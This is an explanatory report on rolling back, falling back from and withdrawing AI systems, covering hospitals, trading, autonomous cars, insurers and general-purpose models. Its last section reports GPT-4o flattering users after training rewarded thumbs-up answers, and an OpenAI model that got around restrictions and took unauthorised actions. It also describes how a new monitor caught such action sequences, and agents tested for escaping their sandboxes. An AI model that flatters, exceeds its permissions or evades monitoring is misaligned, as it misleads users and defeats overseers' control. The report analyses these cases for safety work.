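Feedback can also have the opposite effect. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If doctors believe it and give comfort care instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the prediction will look correct in the records. The next model learns from that death and predicts more deaths. In simulations with intensive-care records from 1996 to 2019, the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model expected to die, started at 20% and rose with each update. The area under the curve stayed stable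 because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, so a hospital that monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

In the same study, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did worse than one updated on clean data, but better than one updated with feedback. An old version can therefore be better than its successor. Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst case, because every false prediction that the simulated doctors trusted came true. When the doctors trusted the model less, false positives usually rose much more slowly.

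The two studies disagree about how well the damage can be repaired. Adam and colleagues found that leaving out every new case the model had rated positive worked almost as well as removing only the mislabelled ones. Vaid and colleagues found that neither removing the patients whose predictions staff had acted on nor marking them in the data fully restored performance. When the mortality model came after a very effective kidney model, these measures made no noticeable difference. Removing the patients whose predictions were acted on also leaves few examples of the outcome the model should learn to predict. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least record when and how staff act on a prediction, since without such records nobody can tell which outcomes the model has influenced.

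The hospital can avoid much of the problem by choosing between versions based on how patients fare. In comments published by the Science Media Centre on another study of clinical prediction, Ibrahim Habli of the University of York likewise warned against judging such technology only by its accuracy. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns some wards to version 3 and others to version 4, and help prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations that each version flags. Then 55 of every 100 patients in danger will deteriorate under version 3 and 40 under version 4. This comparison ranks the versions correctly, but it exposes patients to both and may take months.

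### Knight Capital's rollback in 2012

A rollback can also fail because something outside the restored version has changed. One example involves an automated trading system that used fixed rules, not a learning model. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its system sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

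The cause went back nine years to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

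In July 2012, Knight installed code for a new kind of order, which reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. The system made four million trades from 212 customer orders.

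In one attempt to fix the problem while the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders with the reused marker were still arriving, and these then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The rollback made the loss worse because it restored the old code without the conditions that had made it safe. The SEC does not estimate how much of the loss came from this step.

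Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody had set these messages up as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the system would have been safer than changing code during trading, because staff would not have needed to know which version was at fault. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

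Rolling back an AI system can fail if its input data has changed since the earlier version was in use. If a hospital's laboratory changes its unit for kidney function and only version 4 of the hospital's ranking model contains the conversion, version 3 will misread every new value. The hospital can test for this by running version 3 on live data, with its output hidden from staff, and checking whether the rankings are sensible. Testing it on last year's stored data would miss the change.

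Knight's experience also qualifies the advice to keep old versions. A stray setting can start an old version left on a live server, so old versions should be in storage, where staff can restore them deliberately.

### Weaknesses that return with the old version

An old version also brings back security flaws that engineers have since repaired. Suppose version 4 of the ranking software closed a gap that let anyone on the hospital's network read patient records. Restoring all of version 3 would reopen that gap while staff were busy with another problem. If the supplier published the repair, attackers may know where the gap is. An attacker could even try to cause the rollback, for example by feeding the system enough strange data to trigger it.

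Storing the model separately from the software around it lets the hospital run version 3's model inside version 4's repaired software, though it must test that combination beforehand. This doesn't help if the weakness is in the model. For example, if a developer trained a newer version of a language model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, rolling back restores a version that follows them. A filter might block known attacks but miss variations.

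The operator can test a rollback target by saving every attack that led to a repair and running them all against the old version on an isolated machine. It should also check the version's software libraries against current lists of known flaws. A version that fails should not be a rollback target until engineers repair it, and the plan should name another.

### Choosing a target that will work

Comparing each update with a fixed reference version is the easiest protection against bio-creep, because many small losses then show up as one large one. But if the reference was weak, a system can lose most of its later progress and still pass. Comparing each update with both the first approved version and the best version so far guards against both problems. The reference versions don't have to be fit for deployment, so one with a security flaw can still be run on an isolated machine for comparison.

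Rescoring the stored versions on current data is probably the most useful test, because it can reveal changed conditions, older faults and gradual losses together. An operator could do this every month to keep an up-to-date ranking of rollback targets, instead of assuming that the previous version is the best. But the ranking is only as reliable as the labels, and the hospital's labels are unreliable as long as nurses act on the model's output.

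The absolute floor should apply to the rollback target as well as to the current version. In the ten-update example, a floor of 85% rules out going back three versions, to 84.4%, but allows going back four, to 85.2%. If no stored version reaches the floor, the operator should switch to the fallback, even if an old version is better than the current one.

Rehearsals can test whether the old version still starts, reads today's data and works with the programs that depend on it, which a score can't measure. A rehearsal with the new orders might have shown Knight that removing its new code would set off Power Peg. But rehearsals also carry risks. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A rehearsal therefore shouldn't end until someone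 has checked that all test data and temporary settings are gone.

None of these measures helps when one fault affects every version. Successive versions usually share data feeds, much of their code and many of their training records. The hospital's paper score protects better against a laboratory fault because it doesn't use laboratory values. It would protect less well if nurses copied the vital signs from the electronic record that supplies the model, or if they were out of practice with the score. To check, the hospital can list everything the score depends on and, in a rehearsal, disconnect the model's data sources one at a time. If nurses can't complete the score without the electronic record, they need a way to take the readings at the bedside.

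## What takes over when the AI is switched off?

When no stored version is good enough, something other than the model has to do the work. Even a sound fallback can fail if it takes over too late, depends on the same broken data as the model, or receives more cases than it can handle. Aircraft and robot engineers have studied the timing problem most closely, and for some machines they can prove that the fallback will take over early enough.

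### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, which allows a machine to use software that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simpler controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine and chooses between the two controllers. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

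Later work calls this family of designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs only one manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

The simple controller must take over while it can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A car one metre from a wall at 50 km/h is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

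Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the current state and T the time until the next check. The decision module leaves the complex controller in command only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, T) contains every state the machine could reach before the next check with the complex controller in command. If even one of those states lies outside R, the module switches immediately, while the machine is still inside.

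Suppose a warehouse cart is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second. Its simple controller only brakes, at 2 m/s², so the cart needs 4 metres to stop. But the complex controller could accelerate before the next check, at up to 1 m/s². If the next check is half a second away, the cart could cover 2.1 metres and reach 4.5 metres per second, and it would then need another 5.1 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when the wall is 7.2 metres away. The distance depends on how often it checks and how well the brakes work:

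| Time between checks | Braking | Distance at which the module must switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2 m/s² | 7.2 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 2 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.5 m/s² (wet floor) | 8.9 m |

Like V1 in a takeoff, the switching distance marks the last moment to begin stopping, though the module recalculates it at every check.

### What the proof requires

The proof works from one check to the next. If the cart starts inside R, and every state it could reach before the next check is also inside R, it will be inside R at that check. If not, the simple controller takes over from inside R and, by definition, keeps the cart there. To make this argument, engineers need:

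- a definition of the admissible states
- a model of how the machine moves, with limits on disturbances such as a wet floor
- a proof that the simple controller never leaves R if it starts there
- a calculation of Reach(x, T) that may include impossible states but never omits a possible one
- a decision module and a simple controller that run correctly and on time.

Nothing on the list requires the complex controller to behave well. Engineers need to know only the limits of what it can make the machine do, so the method suits learned models. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer holds if all three parts run on one computer and that computer crashes.

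Calculating the reachable states can also take a lot of computation. The design in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* recalculates them while the vehicle is moving, and switches if they overlap with an obstacle or with the places another vehicle could reach. Shrinking R by a fixed margin, based on how fast the state can change and the time until the next check, takes less computation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this method common. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between calculating on the move, which burdens a small computer, and calculating beforehand, which produces cautious sets that reduce performance. A cautious set makes the cart brake unnecessarily.

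The module must also decide when to hand control back. If it did so as soon as the cart was back inside R, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the simple controller to stay in command for a minimum "dwell time", an exit condition measured in seconds, so that the machine settles first.

### When no state is safe

A stopped cart is usually safe, but a lender that switches off its model has no similarly safe option. If it approves every application, it loses money and leaves some people with debts they can't repay. If it refuses every application, it turns away people who would have repaid. If it makes everyone wait, a family may lose the house they were buying. A medical chatbot that stops answering does little harm to someone with a cold, but may do a lot of harm to someone with chest pain who doesn't know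 to call an ambulance.

The proof doesn't carry over either. Nobody has a model of borrowers or patients reliable enough to calculate every state they could reach, and people would disagree about which states are admissible. A lender can still use the idea of acting while recovery is possible, by treating a decision as recoverable until it takes effect.

Suppose the model approves 400 loans a day, the lender pays out each loan two days after approval, and staff can review 400 loans a day. If the lender checks the model's input data daily, a fault can affect at most 400 approvals before anyone notices, and staff can review them all before any are paid out. If it checks weekly, a fault can affect 2,800 approvals, and 2,000 of those loans will already have been paid out. The lender could check more often, delay payouts or keep more reviewers. These measures work only for faults that a quick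 check can find, such as values in the wrong unit. A slow rise in bad loans may take months to show, after the money has gone out.

The lender also has to choose a default action for cases that nobody can review in time. It makes sense to prefer reversible actions. A bank can release a held payment a day later, but it may never recover one sent to a fraudster. Holding every payment would still be a poor default if some of them are wages, so one default is unlikely to suit all cases.

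### Layers with different inputs

Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe a fallback for decisions of this kind. They work at Trustly, a company that handles payments directly from bank accounts and estimates the risk of fraud in each one. The estimate uses data from the customer's bank, and with thousands of banks connected, some of them will be unavailable at any given time. The architecture has a main model and three fallback steps:

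| Step | What it needs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | All groups of input data and the model service | Normal operation |
| Model trained without the affected data | The remaining groups and the model service | Missing or corrupted data from a bank |
| Another attempt with the main model or another available one | Enough time, and a service that recovers quickly | Brief outages and slow answers |
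| Small model inside the payment software | A few inputs and the payment software | Loss of the entire model service |

The operator could instead train one model that tolerates missing data. Polleti and colleagues prefer separate models because the operator can measure each one's performance before an outage, whereas it is hard to predict how much worse a single model will perform when some of its inputs disappear.

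Covering every combination of missing data can require many fallback models. Three groups of data need six models, one for each pair of groups and one for each single group. For N groups, the maximum is 2ᴺ − 2, which counts every combination with at least one group present and one missing, so five groups need 30 models and ten need 1,022. Polleti and colleagues give the maximum as N!, which is correct only for two or three groups and would give 120 for five. An operator can keep far fewer. With three groups, three models that each use a single group cover every case in which at least one group is still available, and a larger model is worth keeping only if it performs noticeably better.

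Retries use up time. If the payment software waits 300 milliseconds for an answer and each attempt may take 100, three failed attempts leave no time for a fallback. Polleti and colleagues suggest running the fallback models at the same time as the main one, so that their answers are ready, and doing this only for large payments to save computing power. When too much traffic is causing the failures, retries also add to that traffic.

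The company reports how much accuracy each layer loses. On a measure of how well a model finds fraud without flagging honest payments, the largest gap between the main model and one with missing data was about 9%. The gap for the small model inside the payment software was 58%. Less than one payment in ten million reaches the small model, so the average loss is tiny. But a long outage of the model service would send every payment to it, and fraudsters who noticed could take advantage.

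The layers help only if they fail at different times. Suppose each of three layers is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each layer's downtime comes from one shared data feed, they are all down together for roughly nine hours a year or more. Adding a fourth layer that uses the same feed would not reduce those nine hours. An operator should list what each layer depends on, as with the hospital's paper score, and look for anything they all share. Trustly's last layer depends on the payment software, but that is acceptable because without it there are no payments to assess.

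### A car that stops

When an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it enters a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane if its steering may be unreliable. Stopping is often safe, but this depends on what surrounds the car, which the car may not detect.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. According to Cruise's November 2023 recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and so tried to move the car out of traffic. The recall covered 950 cars,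 and Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible fallback, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it was safe only if the software correctly identified what the car had hit, and the same software had just misjudged the collision. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, a car with a person underneath it was outside the set of states from which pulling over was safe. A fallback that moves the vehicle needs more reliable information than one that keeps it still, and the car's information may be less reliable after a crash.

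### Too many cars asking for help

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the same city on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

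Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some blocking intersections. A resident quoted in a separate Fortune article (2025) counted five at the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves, then resumed service on Sunday evening.

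Each car was acting cautiously, and the requests would have caused little trouble if they had come one at a time. Waymo did not publish its numbers, so as a made-up example, suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and the fleet normally sends two. If an outage raises this to 14, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 12 minutes. Any fallback with a fixed capacity builds up a backlog like this once requests arrive faster than it can answer them.

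According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car as independent.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively. This reduces the number of requests but also removes a check, which could be dangerous if a car is wrong about the situation, as Cruise's was. A fleet needs a limit on how many cars may wait for help at once, and a rule for what the other cars do when the fleet reaches that limit.

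In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and must monitor and report on vehicles in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

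The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". A draft amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaced a leftover reference to a "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term. The newer term is more accurate, because a car that stops in a junction reduces some risks and creates others.

Reporting duties may miss those other risks. In *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, the engineering body SAE pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not one that stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users while stopping. Later amendments changed the fallback requirements, so the comment may not apply to the adopted rules. An operator can record both kinds of event anyway, since the two San Francisco cases suggest that this is how stopping manoeuvres cause harm.

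### Do people lose the skill?

Many plans name people as the fallback. People understand unusual cases better than a small model does, but they may have lost practice while the AI did the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre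 after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If adenomas were equally common in the two groups, the endoscopists found none in about one patient in 17 in whom they would previously have found at least one.

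But the study did not assign doctors at random to use AI or not, and the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. This freed capacity for other patients on the waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have confounded the results. They also note that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

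The results with AI are also a reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without it in the first. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain here would have brought the rate to 34%. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI on, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

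In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that skills shift but disputed that this is always harmful. Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel or judging what they find. The shift becomes unsafe if the institution fails to preserve the skills it will need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses for better trials to test.

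### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two other studies did not find a loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. But three years of practice can improve a doctor's skill, which could hide a loss due to AI.

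Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the Polish one, so the levels in the table are not comparable between studies:

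| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their apparent gain after the AI was removed largely disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss like the one in Poland.

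The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. However, the Japanese doctors were also using AI in parallel, and they showed no loss. Even a temporary loss would be a problem in an emergency, because a fallback has to work on the first day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

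An operator should therefore measure unaided performance instead of assuming that it has fallen or held up. Even if skill is intact, switching off the AI removes any benefit it provided. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports on 42 US veterans' facilities that received an AI system and 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the system and fell slightly elsewhere. The study did not test unaided skill, and the network has since decided to buy the system for all its facilities. If doctors then use it in every procedure, the network will not know how well they perform without it.

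### Enough people

A fallback can also fail because there aren't enough skilled people. The insurer's model decides 10,000 claims a day. If one worker can decide 40 a day, the insurer needs 250 workers to replace it. If only 50 remain, they decide 2,000 claims a day and the backlog grows by 8,000, reaching 40,000 after a five-day week. Even if the model then returns and handles all new claims, the 50 workers need another 20 working days to clear the backlog.

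This affects the choice between switching off a flawed model and leaving it on while a replacement is tested. In the earlier timetable, the first canary stage lasts 37.5 days, and the new model decides 2,000 claims a day. If the insurer switches off the old model for that period, staff decide another 2,000 a day and the backlog grows by 6,000 a day, to 225,000. If the insurer leaves the old model on, it makes about 6,000 extra errors. For most kinds of claim, 6,000 wrong decisions that customers can appeal are probably better than 225,000 undecided claims.

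A partial switch may be better than either. The insurer can give its staff the 2,000 claims a day where a mistake would do the most harm, and leave the rest to the old model as long as it stays above the absolute floor. This isn't possible if the input data are corrupted and no decision can be trusted. In that case, the insurer needs an order of priority written beforehand.

Staff should handle claims in order of the harm that waiting would do, which they should be able to judge from facts on the claim form. The order must not come from the model that has just been switched off. Suppose 1,200 of the day's claims are urgent, for example because a fire has left a family without a home. Another 3,000 are so small that a fixed rule can pay them at once, with a sample checked later. The 50 workers decide all the urgent claims and 800 of the remaining 5,800, so 5,000 are left over each day. After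 two days, a new ordinary claim will wait more than 12 days, and the insurer should warn customers of this.

The figure of 40 claims per worker may also be too high, because people who are out of practice work more slowly and some will be ill or on holiday. If 40 of the 50 workers are present and each decides 30 claims, they decide 1,200, which is just enough to cover the urgent ones. The insurer therefore can't safely keep fewer than 50 workers. It would need about 290 to decide the ordinary claims as well.

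Hiring temporary workers may not fill the gap. New workers need training, and if several insurers buy the same model from one supplier, a fault in it will have them all hiring in the same week. Managers also have an incentive to cut the remaining staff, who seem to have little to do in an ordinary month. The plan should state the minimum number of staff and require the insurer to reduce the model's share of decisions if staffing falls below it.

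### Drills

The insurer can learn how many cases its staff can really handle without the AI only by running a drill. The drill should record how many cases people decide per hour, how many they get wrong and how long they take to start. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, in routine practice or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Simulation is safer where the AI clearly helps, because a drill on real patients deprives them of that help.

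Small drills are better at showing whether people know what to do than at measuring a loss of skill. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. A test using recordings in which experts have already marked every growth would need far fewer cases, because any missed growth would certainly be a mistake.

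Everyone who may be on duty has to take part. If 60 nurses share the wards' night shifts and five attend each monthly drill, including them all takes at least a year. The drill should also be large enough to resemble a real failure. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked during small outages, so a test with a few cars would probably have raised no concern. The hospital could switch off the ranking on every ward at once, at a busy hour, with extra nurses standing by, and check whether staff finish the paper scores before the next round is due.

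## How have AI developers withdrawn or suspended general-purpose models?

When a developer switches off a general-purpose language model, all its users lose it at once, including any hospital or insurer that has built a service on it. Developers therefore have good reason to try milder measures first. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe a range of these measures for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They were mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of the measures also suit less serious faults.

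### From a blocked user to a full withdrawal

| Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of users |
| Limits on functions | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can take into account, or stop customers from training it further |
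| Limits on purposes | Ban high-stakes uses, offer only specialised versions, or cut off the model's access to the web and other software |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power to its servers, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review approves |

A developer can combine these five types. For example, it might cut off the general public but keep emergency services connected, provided it has already drawn up a list of approved customers. O'Brien and colleagues treat returning to an earlier version as a fallback for customers who lose the main model, rather than as one of the five types. They warn that the developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it can't tell whether they share the fault.

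O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into four stages. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services affect safety, and decides who may act. It then monitors the model and analyses each alert to separate real incidents from false alarms. During execution, staff first contain the damage, for example by closing an account, and then repair the cause, which can take much longer. Recovery includes deciding whether the model may return and finding out why nobody foresaw the problem. They also advise developers to write exceptions into their service contracts, because a promise of constant availability could push developers to restore a dangerous model too soon.

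In one of the paper's invented cases, a model starts giving irrelevant answers at 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The head of the night team then shuts the model down completely, which the written plan allows them to do without first contacting the chief executive.

The automatic limit in this example would take effect later than it seems. At first, 15% of answers are irrelevant, but users see only a tenth of these because other software uses the rest, so they can mark at most 1.5% of all answers as irrelevant. If the limit is measured against all answers, it takes effect only when the irrelevant share has doubled to 30%, and only if users mark every irrelevant answer they see.

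### Why a developer might not act

Some of the obstacles concern detection. Staff may have more data than they can examine, and after too many false alarms they start to ignore real ones. A skilled attacker, or the model itself, may evade monitoring. Some harms build up across society without producing a clear incident, and O'Brien and colleagues were unsure whether their measures would work against these harms at all.

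Commercial risks can also deter developers from withdrawing a model. A withdrawal can break customers' products, damage the developer's reputation and send business to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days in 2022, before many products could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would be less willing to act once more people relied on their models.

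### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI faced its first large test of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was so agreeable that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations of the problem.

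The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

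The combined update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No release test measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a canary release, and a larger one would probably not have helped. It measured whether users liked the answers, and people like answers more when they are flattering, so the model's flattery improved the result. Because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data in training, both the training and the trial could reward flattery.

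The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Recognising the problem had taken about three days, so earlier detection would have saved more time than a faster rollback.

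OpenAI made the decision itself and names no individual. It set no exit condition for the faulty update, but it changed the conditions for releasing later ones:

- Invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and users like the new version.
- The release process includes tests for flattery.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
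- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- OpenAI announces small updates as well as large ones, with their known limitations.

OpenAI does not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, to stop a release. O'Brien and colleagues describe one possible arrangement, the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to halt production. But giving every tester a veto could block too many good updates. If 20 testers each independently objected to 5% of good updates, 64% of those updates would get at least one objection, and about 8% would get three or more. A company could choose the threshold by checking which past objections proved justified.

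The rollback suggests that users' dependence on a model does less to deter a developer from withdrawing it when an earlier version can replace it. Hundreds of millions of people kept a working chatbot, and the update was too recent for many of them to rely on it. But OpenAI gives no figures for flattery in the version it restored. Since the release process had no test for flattery, the company probably had no fixed standard for judging that version either.

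### A model that OpenAI paused before release

The toolkit of O'Brien and colleagues mainly concerns models that customers already use, but developers have also suspended a model available only to their own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI paused access in 2026 after the model sometimes got around restrictions and took unauthorised actions during monitored internal use. The company's release tests had not captured this behaviour.

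OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or what staff used in the meantime. A replacement mattered less than it would have for a public service, because no outside customers depended on the model.

The company turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. The largest change was a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The earlier controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to an unacceptable result. CUSUM similarly adds up small pieces of evidence that would not justify an alarm on their own.

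If the new monitor detects a possible problem, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue. This resolves false alarms quickly. But the user wants the task finished and may approve too readily, so a serious alert should go to someone else.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff judged the missed actions to be low-severity. By 20 July, several weeks after access returned, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

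This was a real exit condition, but a weak one. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed or whether it set a pass mark beforehand. Even if the safeguards had caught all of 30 replayed incidents, they could still miss up to about 10% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. The safeguards had also been designed with these failures in mind. A stricter test would withhold some incidents from the engineers who build the safeguards and use only those for the final check. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended that outsiders help test a model before it returns, but OpenAI mentions no outside testers in this case.

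OpenAI searched more actively for unknown faults during another pause, in September 2026. It had stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The pause also covered the use of those models inside the company, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October.

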